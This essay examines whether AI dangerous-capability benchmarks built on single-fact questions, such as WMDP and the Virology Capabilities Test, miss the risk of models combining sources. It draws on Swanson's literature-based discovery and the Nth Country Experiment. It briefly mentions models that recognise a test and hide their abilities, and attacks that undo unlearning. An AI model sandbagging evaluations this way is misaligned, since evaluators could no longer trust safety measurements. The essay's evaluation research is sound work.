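# Do AI Capability Tests Built on Single Facts Miss the Risk from Combining Sources?

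## What single-fact tests measure and what combining sources adds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could substantially help someone cause serious harm, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack. AI developers run these tests on their new models, and government institutes and independent research groups run their own. Many of the tests, especially in biology, consist of separate questions, each with a right answer. But someone carrying out a harmful project would have to find many pieces of information, fit them together, put them into a workable order and act on them. It is therefore unclear how well a score on separate questions measures the help a model could give with the whole project.

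Decisions about safeguards depend on these scores. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. Legislators also rely on testing. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the EU's AI Act mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and that state laws in California and New York require public reporting of safety evaluations.

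### Uplift, and why the internet is the yardstick

Evaluators want to know a model's uplift, which is how much better people do with it than with the resources they already had, usually the internet. A model that can recite a chemistry textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three developers' biological thresholds, each of which uses some version of this idea. Anthropic asks whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Google DeepMind uses the word "uplift" and applies it to actors with low to medium resources. OpenAI's High level depends on whether a model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", where counterfactual means beyond what they could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

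Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn uplift into a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

HAI is the performance of people who have the model, and H is the performance of people who have only search engines and manuals. U is the ratio of HAI to H. If 20 in 100 people finish a task with the internet and 60 in 100 finish it when they also have a model, U is 3. U is also 3 if the figures are 1 and 3 in 100, so the ratio means little without the raw rates. When nobody succeeds without the model, H is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a sign of a wholly new capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. In a small study, however, H can be zero by chance. For example, if 3 percent of people would succeed without the model, a group of 20 will contain no successes slightly more than half the time.

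They also recommend testing the model alone, which may be the most useful part of the design for studying how sources are combined. If the model alone does as well as the people who use it, those people may only be passing on its answer, and the model has probably combined the sources. If people with the model beat both the model alone and the unaided group, the people are doing some of the work themselves. A set of questions put to a model has no human participants, so it gives only the model-alone figure, which can suggest uplift but cannot measure it.

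Comparing a model with the internet probably matters more for combined information than for single facts. Most facts in a textbook or published paper can be found with a short search, so a model that supplies one saves a few minutes. Combining twenty such facts from several fields into one plan might take an untrained person months, and a search engine helps with only part of that work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives some idea of how a developer grades this difference. Its lowest tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, defined by minimal advantage over public information, includes a model that aggregates public information "within distinct domains". The next tier covers help similar to direct contact with an expert, which a non-specialist would struggle to get from the open internet or manuals. None of the table's examples mentions a model that joins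 public information *across* domains, which is harder to classify.

The baseline for measuring uplift also varies between studies and is changing over time. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and they described control groups with anything from basic web search to human experts on call. AI is now built into everyday tools, so people in an "internet only" group may be getting AI help as well. If they are, measured uplift shrinks even though the model is just as useful. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, because the baseline rises gradually and hides a large change in what people can do. OpenAI's choice of 2021 as a fixed reference avoids this problem, but the comparison is hard to run because nobody can search the internet of 2021 any more.

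### From a single fact to a whole task

Current evaluations differ substantially in methods, purpose and terminology, according to the *Issue Brief* on the taxonomy of evaluations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds such tests, describes a range from multiple-choice exams through open-ended research questions to tasks for agents, which are AI models that work in a loop with tools such as search, code and files. Three kinds of task are enough for the argument about combining sources, and an invented gardening example can illustrate them all.

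A couple have moved to a village in chalk hills and want to grow blueberries. They own two books, a fruit manual and a guide to the county's soils. According to the manual, which doesn't mention the village, blueberries need acid soil, and in alkaline soil their leaves turn yellow and the bushes dwindle. The soil guide describes the village's soil as chalky and alkaline but contains nothing about blueberries.

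A single-fact item is a test question that one fact or one source can answer, such as "What kind of soil do blueberries need?" or "What is the soil like in this village?" Such a question can be very hard. Most people who don't live near the village couldn't answer the second one, even though it takes only one fact. Well-known question sets in biology, including WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test, present their questions one at a time. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes WMDP as built to help models "unlearn" hazardous information, and SecureBio presents the Virology Capabilities Test as a test of tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually gain by practice).

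A multi-source question needs information from two or more sources. An example is "What will happen to a blueberry bush planted in open ground in this village?" The bush will turn yellow and fail, but neither book contains that answer. The reader has to go from the village to its alkaline soil, and then from alkaline soil to what happens to the bush. Each of these steps is a hop. The alkaline soil is the bridge, the intermediate answer that links one hop to the next, and the question gives no hint of it.

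A workflow task has several dependent steps and ends in a plan, a file or a physical result. Suppose the couple ask for a plan that will get them a bowl of home-grown blueberries within three years. The open ground is unsuitable, so they need large pots and acid compost. They need two varieties, because the bushes crop better when different varieties grow together. The tap water in chalk country is hard and will slowly turn the compost alkaline, so they need a rainwater barrel in place before the first dry spell. They also need netting to keep birds off before the fruit ripens. If the plan gets everything right except the water, they may still lose the bushes. A tester who cares about the harvest therefore has to measure end-to-end success, which means the completion of every required step.

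Multi-source questions and workflow tasks are both composed tasks. Composed tasks have started to appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests and safeguards. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one such task, in which a model works through a simulated laboratory workflow.

### The parts of combining

"Combining sources" is a loose phrase for several different jobs. The blueberry plan involves five:

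1. Finding the pieces. Nothing in the fruit manual points to the county soil guide. The couple have to realise that soil is the problem before they know which book to open.
2. Joining them. With both pages open on the table, somebody still has to notice that the second page settles what the first page leaves conditional.
3. Resolving conflicts. The fruit manual may recommend generous watering from the tap, which is sound advice in most counties and bad advice in this one. Two manuals may give different limits for soil acidity. A reader has to decide which source applies.
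4. Ordering the pieces into steps. The compost goes in before the bushes, and the barrel has to fill before the drought.
5. Carrying the steps out. Someone has to lift the pots, and to learn by feel how damp the compost should be.

A model may be good at one of these and poor at another, and most test formats don't measure them separately. In a closed-book test, the model answers from what it learned in training, without documents or search. If it gets the village question wrong, it may never have learned about the soil, or it may have known both facts and failed to connect them. In the supplied-documents condition, the tester provides both books, so a wrong answer points much more clearly to a failure to connect the facts. An agent that has to do its own searching for the plan faces the first four jobs at once, which is more realistic but makes it harder to tell why the agent failed.

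The fifth job limits what any information can achieve. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes each would-be attacker as standing on a partly built ladder. AI can add rungs such as information, code, plans and help with failures, but it cannot supply materials, equipment or laboratory access. The ladder also explains why an expert who already knows how the pieces fit gains little from a model that fits them together, while a novice might gain a lot from the same model, provided that the novice can carry out the result.

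### Three forms of the claim

The charge that single-fact tests miss the risk from combining sources is really three claims, and each needs different evidence.

Single-fact tests may understate risk, because a model can assemble from sources what it does not already know. SecureBio says one of the main uses of testing is to rule out risks. If a model does badly on a thorough test and clearly lacks certain knowledge, we can be more confident that it does not pose the corresponding danger. That inference is reasonable as long as the model cannot obtain the missing knowledge. A model with a search tool can look it up, so a closed-book score rules out much less than it seems to. SecureBio accepts part of this, since it describes scores as typically lower bounds that tools and further training can raise. OpenAI likewise treats a single round of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance,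 as a lower bound on what later users might achieve. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues more broadly that capabilities that look manageable in isolation can create new risks in combination, and that a test can confirm that a capability is present but can never prove it absent. Its examples concern models that recognise a test and hide what they can do, so applying the argument to biology is an analogy that needs its own evidence.

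Single-fact tests may *overstate* risk, because a model can know every part and fail to join them. A student who has memorised both gardening books may still plant the bushes in the chalk. Researchers use the term compositionality gap for how often a model fails a combined question although it answers each part correctly. If the gap is large, a high score on single facts is a poor guide to how well the model combines them. OpenAI's governance framework allows for this, since under it some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. Scores can also be high because of leakage, where the answers got into the training data and the model memorised them. SecureBio lists this among the known faults of such tests. Even if every answer is correct, the fifth job still has to be done.

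The remaining claim is that single-fact tests may no longer be informative because their scores are saturated, meaning so high that a test no longer separates one model from another. If two models both get nearly every question right, the test can't show that one is far better at building plans out of what it finds. A saturated test also can't rule anything out, which was its most useful function. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* what such data can reveal about new AI capabilities, and Epoch AI finds it hard to infer any definite level of risk from a saturated score. SecureBio is more optimistic, arguing that testers can keep an unbroken record of progress as long as they run each new test on some of the same models as the old one, and that even a saturated test can remain a meaningful indicator.

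A single-fact test can both overstate and understate what the same model can do. It overstates the model's ability if the model can recall the facts but fails to combine them without documents, and understates it if the model can use a search tool to combine facts it never learned. To tell which error is larger, a tester has to test the same model on both the separate facts and the combined task, under stated conditions.

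### Why most of the evidence comes from biology

OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations mainly because it judges the potential harm to be greater than for chemical, nuclear or radiological threats. Nuclear weapons are also hard to study in the open because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and the physical obstacles are formidable. In its 2025 update, OpenAI listed biology and chemistry among the areas with "mature evaluations" and left nuclear and radiological risk in a category for further research. Biology was also the most common main subject of the 16 human-participant studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, accounting for six of them.

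Cybersecurity also has many tests, but a cyber operation happens entirely on computers, so a tester can build a practice network and watch a model attempt the whole thing. Nobody can do the equivalent with a dangerous pathogen. Biological testers must use questions, written plans, simulations and harmless substitutes, then infer from the results what would happen in the real case. Biology is therefore the field that relies most on drawing conclusions about the whole from tests of its parts.

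Publishing biological tests can also do harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting tiers discusses information hazards, which are risks that arise from the spread of true information. A detailed account of a biological test, for example, might draw attention to the misuse the test was meant to guard against. Tests on harmless subjects avoid that danger, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that performance on a safe stand-in does not always predict performance on the task of concern. They want researchers to demonstrate the link before relying on it. A model that easily combines information from two gardening books may not do as well with two virology papers.

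## How combined sources can reveal what no single source contains

The couple with the blueberries are invented, but in 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found that medical researchers had left similarly easy conclusions undrawn. He used the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published papers but that nobody has published, often because the papers belong to specialties whose researchers take little notice of each other's work.

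### Swanson's A–B–C model

*Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) reviews ten years of this work and describes the pattern with three letters. Some papers show that A, such as a dietary factor, changes a bodily condition, B. Other papers show that B affects the course of a disease, C. Anyone who read both sets could suspect that A affects C, so "Does A affect C?" is a two-hop question with B as the bridge.

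Swanson used citations to judge whether anybody had already made the connection. If the A–B papers and the B–C papers never cite each other, and hardly any other paper cites them together, possibly nobody has considered them side by side. A researcher might still have had the idea and never written it down. Swanson and Smalheiser accept this, and say they study the printed record, not people's thoughts.

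Conclusions that no one has drawn are only one kind of undiscovered knowledge. In *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, Davies (1989) also lists hidden refutations, where a published result undermines a hypothesis without anyone noticing, and weak pieces of evidence that are stronger when combined.

Swanson's first medical case concerned Raynaud's disease, a circulatory disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. Researchers had reported that patients with Raynaud's could have abnormally viscous blood. Diet researchers had reported that a fatty acid in fish oil makes blood less viscous. Swanson compared 25 articles on fish oil and blood with 34 on how similar changes in the blood might help Raynaud's patients, and found no citations linking the two sets. He proposed that fish oil might help these patients.

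Two years later, in a letter to an information science journal, Swanson pointed to a clinical trial that seemed to support his hypothesis. The full report is DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*. They randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, then exposed the patients' hands to cold and timed the onset of an attack. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from about 31 minutes to about 47. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease, 5 of 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's did not benefit.

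So Swanson's inference was partly right, but the trial added a restriction he had not predicted. The evidence is also limited. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.05 for comparing 5 in 11 with 1 in 9, but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, gives about 0.16 for the same counts. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, Wren (2004) searched for papers on fish oil and Raynaud's and found five. Three were about mining text for discoveries, one was the 1989 trial, and one reported no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's accompanied another disorder.

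It is also unclear how much Swanson's work influenced the trial. DiGiacomo and colleagues said they were interested in these fatty acids because they improve the response of blood vessels to a poor blood supply, a reason a specialist could have reached alone. Someone may already have thought of the link without publishing it.

Swanson's next case, magnesium and migraine, has a similar complication. In 1988 he described eleven indirect connections suggesting that a lack of magnesium contributes to migraine, and more than a dozen research groups later reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when patients took it. But the direct link was already in print. *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (Swanson, 2011) describes a 1973 report by a German doctor, Vosgerau, that magnesium injections had ended migraine attacks in ten patients. Other papers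 cited that report only twice in the next fifteen years. Swanson mentioned it in 1988 along with a few other neglected reports, and citations to three of them rose from 2 before that year to about 57 in the following decade. Nearly all of the citing papers cited Swanson too. He had given people a reason to believe the link by supplying eleven ways it might work.

### Why selecting is harder than joining

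Even if A affects B and B affects C, A may not affect C. The effect on B may be too small to matter, or A may also affect C by another route that cancels the effect through B. Swanson and Smalheiser encountered conflicting evidence about indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug. Clinical evidence suggested it might protect people against Alzheimer's disease, but an indirect connection they found suggested it might make patients' thinking worse. They wrote that the purpose of an A–B–C chain was to draw attention to a link that might be worth investigating, not to "prove" it.

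There are far too many such chains to investigate. Wren built a network from almost 12.9 million records in MEDLINE, a large index of medical papers. The network had 112,805 items, such as genes, diseases and drugs, and about 10.9 million direct links between them. A link meant only that two items had appeared in the same title or abstract. The average item had roughly 190 links, but some had far more. The word "blood" appeared in 17.5 percent of all records. Almost anything in medicine is therefore linked to a common term like "blood", and through it to most other things. Wren concluded that inferable links are "extraordinarily abundant" and that the real problem is working out which are informative.

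Looking only at pairs with no direct A–C paper doesn't narrow the search much either, because two randomly chosen terms usually have no paper in common. Swanson counted 9,284 disease terms and 32,726 substance terms in the medical index, which makes over 300 million possible pairs. In a pilot study, he searched for 846 pairs, most chosen at random, and found no matching article for 789.

One remedy is to rank the candidates. Wren started from a ratio that compares how often two items appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

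$$r(A,B) = \frac{P_{AB}}{P_A \, P_B}$$

P_A and P_B are the shares of records that mention each item, and P_AB is the share that mention both. If A and B each appear in 10 percent of records and are unrelated, they should appear together in 1 percent, and the ratio is 1. A higher ratio suggests a more specific connection. Wren's better method scored each bridge B by the weaker of its two links, since a chain is no stronger than its weakest link, and averaged over all t bridges between A and C:

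$$\text{score}(A,C) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{n=1}^{t} \min\big(r(A,B_n),\, r(B_n,C)\big)$$

This method was much better than counting bridges at recovering important links that researchers had already established, but it did worse on Swanson's two cases. For Raynaud's, fish oil ranked 1,025th when Wren counted bridges and 1,512th with this method. For migraine, magnesium fell from 166th to 458th. Wren's lists mixed known links with new ones, so the items above fish oil were not all false leads. Still, a researcher who spent an hour on each candidate, starting from the top of the bridge-counting list, would have needed about six months of full-time work to reach fish oil.

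Later methods did better. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes a system that used only records from before 1988 and, in its best settings, ranked magnesium first. But its designers already knew the answer they wanted, as did everyone else who tested a system on Swanson's cases. A method tuned to find magnesium may do no better than earlier ones at finding a link that nobody knows yet.

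When nearly all candidate links are false, a reviewer must be extremely good at rejecting false links as well as good at spotting real ones. In a hypothetical case, suppose that 1 in 1,000 candidate links is real, and that a reviewer accepts 90 percent of the real links and 5 percent of the false ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, the reviewer accepts 90 real links and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the accepted links are real. If the reviewer accepted only 1 in 1,000 of the false links, almost half of the accepted links would be real.

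### Language models and literature-based discovery

Researchers call this kind of work literature-based discovery, and many now use language models for it. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) traces automated hypothesis generation to Swanson's programme. *BioVerge* (2025), a benchmark for agents that generate biomedical hypotheses, cites his 1986 paper.

The most useful figure for judging risk would be the share of a model's proposed links that later held up. A tester could give the model only papers from before a certain date, collect its proposals and count how many of them later research confirmed. But the later papers may have leaked into the model's training data. Proposals that nobody has investigated would also look like failures in the totals, even though they haven't been shown to be wrong.

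Two recent tests measure related abilities, but neither gives that share. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads a medical hypothesis and answers whether peer-reviewed evidence supports it. If the model answers yes, it must name the three strongest papers and give an exact title, abstract and supporting quotation for each. The researchers measure how well the model separates true hypotheses from false ones, including the proportion of false ones it rejects, and how many of the cited papers are real. The rejection rate is sensible to measure because it accounted for most of the difference in the invented calculation above. But the test concerns evidence that has already been published. If someone had given a model the fish-oil hypothesis in early 1986, the correct answer would have been no. A high score would show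 that a model is a good checker, which could help a person sort through candidates, but not that it can find links nobody has written down.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) tests something closer to discovery itself. It argues that tests should go beyond "just answering isolated questions", and it has models propose hypotheses, receive feedback from simulations or experiments, and revise. The researchers then score the outcome, such as a physical property of the metal compounds a model proposed. This measures whether a model can improve an idea using feedback on its last attempt. Someone combining two literatures usually has no such feedback until a laboratory runs the experiment.

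Swanson's own record doesn't give a success rate for comparison. By 1996 he and Smalheiser had published seven examples, and other researchers had corroborated several of them. But they had published only the ones they judged good enough, and nobody knows how many other chains they looked at and dropped.

### The compilation rule and the mosaic theory

Governments worried about combined information long before language models existed. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the Obama administration's rules for classifying information, allows US officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the compilation reveals "an additional association or relationship" (section 1.7(e)). That relationship must itself meet the normal standards for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it. The last condition is very close to the definition of a multi-source question.

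To classify information under the order, an official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause, and should leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. The order covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so the compilation rule does not apply if a private person combines forty public papers into something dangerous.

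Lawyers call the idea behind the rule the mosaic theory. According to Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, it is a basic precept of intelligence gathering that items of little or no use separately can become significant in combination. US agencies have used the theory to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public ask for government records. An agency may concede that a document looks harmless but argue that an adversary could combine it with others.

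Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, traces how agencies began using this argument more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Pozen considers the theory "essentially valid" but says that agencies have applied it in ways that are unfalsifiable and open to abuse, and he wants judges to examine such claims more closely. This problem arises because almost any document could reveal something more when combined with others. The agency can say that it cannot explain what would be revealed without revealing it, and the judge cannot know what other information an adversary holds. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, similarly writes that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that people usually offer it as an argument.

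The same criticism applies to warnings about AI. The claim that a model could combine harmless facts into something dangerous could nearly always be true, and it is impossible to refute when stated that loosely. It becomes useful when the person making it specifies what sort of facts the model would combine and what sort of result they would produce, so that someone can test whether the model gets from one to the other.

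### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s an American nuclear weapons laboratory ran such a test with people. Analysts feared that an unspecified "Nth country" would be the next to acquire the bomb. Fulton (1967) explains in a State Department memo, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, that the study examined whether such a country would get substantial help from the open literature.

The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified records, describes the experiment. In 1964 the laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible weapon. Robert Selden joined them the following year, and Pipkorn later left. They could read only unclassified publications, although the laboratory would run calculations for them on its computers. They communicated with the supervising committee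 only in writing, because the managers feared that a raised eyebrow might tell the physicists whether they were on the right track. The work was due to last a year but took about three.

Fulton told his colleagues that the physicists had produced a "workable" design while working part-time. Decades later Dobson recalled a senior Livermore scientist, James Frank, telling him and Selden that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is not convinced. The government has blacked out most of the evaluation, and in the fragments that remain, the laboratory's reviewers report calculations that disagree with the physicists' figures. Wellerstein claims only that the public has no evidence that the design would have worked, not that it would have failed. Records that the National Security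 Archive published in 2025 include Frank's statement to officials that the experiment was a success, but the technical conclusions remain secret. Outsiders therefore can't check the favourable official verdict, which is much the same difficulty that Pozen found with mosaic claims.

Even if the verdict is right, it applies only to a paper design that nobody built. The experiment did not test access to nuclear material, which the National Security Archive describes as still the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, or the tacit knowledge that construction would have required. The physicists also had the advantage of knowing that a solution existed. An AI model may have the same advantage in a test if the question makes it plain that there is an answer.

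The three physicists were not novices. When asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, and said these three were in the top quartile of American PhD physicists. The laboratory had no comparison group of less skilled people working from the same publications, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the sources and how much from the readers. Swanson is a partial counterexample, because he worked in a library school and found medical links that medical researchers had not published. Even so, he and Smalheiser, a medical scientist, wrote that recognising a meaningful connection takes "a high level of subject expertise".

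The fish-oil case, and less certainly the Livermore design, support the claim that people can combine public sources into something that no single source contains. They are poor evidence of how often this works, because people write up the combinations that seem to have succeeded. They also leave open whether an untrained person could do it, with or without a language model to help select and combine the sources.

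## How single-fact tests are built and what their scores show

Swanson and the Livermore physicists had to find their sources, decide which ones mattered and combine them. A multiple-choice question removes most of that work, since it names the subject and lists the answer among the options. Developers still rely heavily on such questions. In June 2025, Epoch AI reviewed the biological-risk testing of eight developers and found that automatically marked questions made up around 40 percent of Anthropic's evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. The most common public question sets were WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. They differ considerably in how much they require test-takers to combine information.

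### WMDP, a proxy for hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 questions: 2,225 on cybersecurity, 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop. Some evaluators now use a smaller version. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports 1,273 questions in biology and 408 in chemistry.

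The writers started with the stages an attacker would have to go through and asked what someone would need to know at each. They could not publish the most dangerous knowledge, so they wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. This approach assumes that a model that fails these questions also lacks the more dangerous knowledge.

Li and colleagues checked that assumption using 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. They tested two open models on these questions and the public set, and each model did about equally well on both. That is encouraging, but it covers only two models, and the same project produced both sets of questions.

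The team also wanted a way to test "unlearning", removing knowledge from a model after training. Their method trains the model to change its internal activity on hazardous text while keeping its activity on ordinary Wikipedia text close to what it was. In a small model called Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, where random guessing gives 25. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. But accuracy on MMLU's ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4 to 22.9 percent, so the removal was less precise than the averages suggest. Researchers still use WMDP to test unlearning, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

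Short, separate questions probably suit unlearning research. If a question requires five facts and a model gets it wrong after unlearning, the researcher can't tell which fact is gone, or whether the model retains all five but can no longer combine them. Using separate questions also makes WMDP a poor measure of how well a model combines facts.

To score a model, Li and colleagues show it a question with four options, labeled A to D, and take the letter it gives the highest probability as its answer. The model writes no explanation, so the score doesn't show how the model chose its answer.

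Most of the biology questions in WMDP seem to need one fact. Epoch AI compares WMDP's questions to those in a science quiz. Nearly half of the cybersecurity questions (1,090 of 2,225) instead require a model to interpret low-level code, program functions or network traffic. The model has to work out what the material does, using what it already knows about computers. This takes some reasoning, but each question is still short and self-contained.

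### Right answers without the question

Some WMDP questions can be answered from the answer options alone. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three models only the options from the 1,273 biology items, and the models scored between 50 and 55 percent. All three answered correctly on 405 items, almost a third of the set, whereas three people guessing independently would all be right on about 20.

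Option length explains part of this. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) puts the figure at 42 percent, and adds that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct when they appear. It also reports that a very small model answered 172 biology items correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, and still answered 39 of them correctly in every order after the researchers deleted the question.

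However, a model that answers correctly without seeing the question may be inferring it rather than exploiting a flaw in the item. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three don't degrade, guess that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that inferring and then solving a missing question can take at least as much skill as answering the original item.

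O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that both things happen in WMDP. They trained one model on ordinary data and others on data with text about dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) filtered out. With the questions restored, the ordinary model scored 73 percent on the 405 suspect items and the most heavily filtered model scored 49 percent. If the only shortcut were to pick the longest option, filtering out the biology text should have made little difference. But 49 percent is well above chance, and above the 35 percent the filtered model scored on the other 868 items, so some cues seem to work with very little knowledge of biology.

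Dropping the 405 items lowers the ordinary model's score from about 53 to 43 percent. A difference that size could easily decide whether a model passes a threshold, although 43 may be too low if some of the discarded items measured real knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tried hiding the options. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. This works for 1,076 of the items. The rest are questions like "Which of the following is the most...?" that make no sense without a list. The filtered models scored at about chance in this format.

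Shortcuts can also make removed knowledge appear to come back. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines 28 cybersecurity items after an attack on a model's unlearning. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 items where the attack raised accuracy, but in only 1 of the other 7. The sample is tiny, but the model may have become better at guessing without recovering the facts.

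### LAB-Bench

The research organisation FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to test whether AI systems could be useful assistants in biology. Developers have adopted parts of it to measure risk, although it was not meant for that.

ProtocolQA, the part most relevant to laboratory work, has 108 questions according to Amazon's evaluation. Each one contains a laboratory procedure with a single planted error, and the model has to choose the correct fix. A gardening version might be a set of instructions for potting blueberries in which someone has changed "acid compost" to "chalky compost". The model would have to notice that this instruction conflicts with a fact it remembers about blueberries. This requires a small amount of combining, but the question already reveals that there is an error.

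Epoch AI objects that ProtocolQA's planted errors may not resemble the mistakes people make in real laboratories. It also objects that the procedures are public, so someone who wanted to follow one could find the correct version. The second objection is persuasive for errors in the text but less so for errors in carrying out the procedure, because correct instructions don't explain why an attempt has failed.

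LitQA consists of questions about the research literature. If the answer is in one paper, the question is a single-source item, however obscure the paper is. The difficulty lies in finding the paper or having already learned the answer. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) classifies LitQA as a test of knowledge, alongside WMDP, and puts ProtocolQA under experimental design.

LAB-Bench's cloning questions, which cover copying and joining DNA in ordinary laboratory work, are probably the closest of the three to a composed task. In cloning, the result of one step limits what is possible in the next, so a person who knows each technique separately can still choose a sequence of steps that fails. But the model selects an answer from a list and doesn't have to produce a plan.

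### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test requires more than plain recall. SecureBio's original version had 322 questions about solving problems in virology laboratories, many with an image. The writers aimed for questions whose answers are not on the internet. To answer one, a virologist may have to connect an experiment's setup and result with past experience of similar failures. Epoch AI considers the test substantially more informative about real risk than either WMDP or LAB-Bench, partly because it targets practical know-how.

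Still, the test leaves out much of the work of combining sources. Each question provides the relevant details in one place and lists the possible conclusions. The model doesn't have to search for documents, decide which of two conflicting papers to trust, or put twenty steps in order.

Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions within their own specialities. The leading model in the original study scored 43.8 percent, as Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report. The experts' score sounds terrible, since random guessing gets 25 percent on WMDP, but the scoring is much stricter. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets out the rule for a revised version of the test. Each question has between four and ten statements, any number of which may be true, and the score is:

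$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{S}_i = S_i\big]$$

N is the number of questions, S_i is the set of true statements in question i, and Ŝ_i is the set the model selected. The bracket equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise, so one misjudged statement makes the whole question score 0. Four statements allow 15 possible selections and ten allow 1,023, so guessing rarely succeeds. A virologist who judges each of five statements correctly three times out of four, with independent errors, will get the whole question right about 24 percent of the time (0.75⁵). An average of 22.1 percent is therefore compatible with considerable expertise.

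This scoring rule resembles end-to-end success only in that one error fails the whole attempt. The steps of a workflow depend on each other, whereas the statements in a question may be independent judgements.

### Where the scores stand

In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public biology benchmarks that Epoch AI examined. By June 2025, they had clearly passed the experts on most of these benchmarks. Epoch AI judged WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, but not the Virology Capabilities Test.

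WMDP's biology questions left the least room for higher scores from the start. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 81.6 percent of them correctly, compared with 59.7 percent of the chemistry questions and 51.8 percent of the cybersecurity questions.

In 2026 Reflection AI gave the revised virology test to thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It used only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that need no image. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4 percent, and Reflection AI's own model, Beam, tied for third with 52 percent. Human experts scored 21.1 percent on the text-only questions. These scores aren't directly comparable with the original 43.8 percent, because the test has been revised and the questions that need images were left out. The comparison also excludes closed models, so it doesn't establish the highest score a current model could reach.

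A top score of 56.4 percent leaves plenty of room for higher scores, so the test isn't saturated in the usual sense. But with only 107 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so the order of the leading models could easily change with a different selection of questions.

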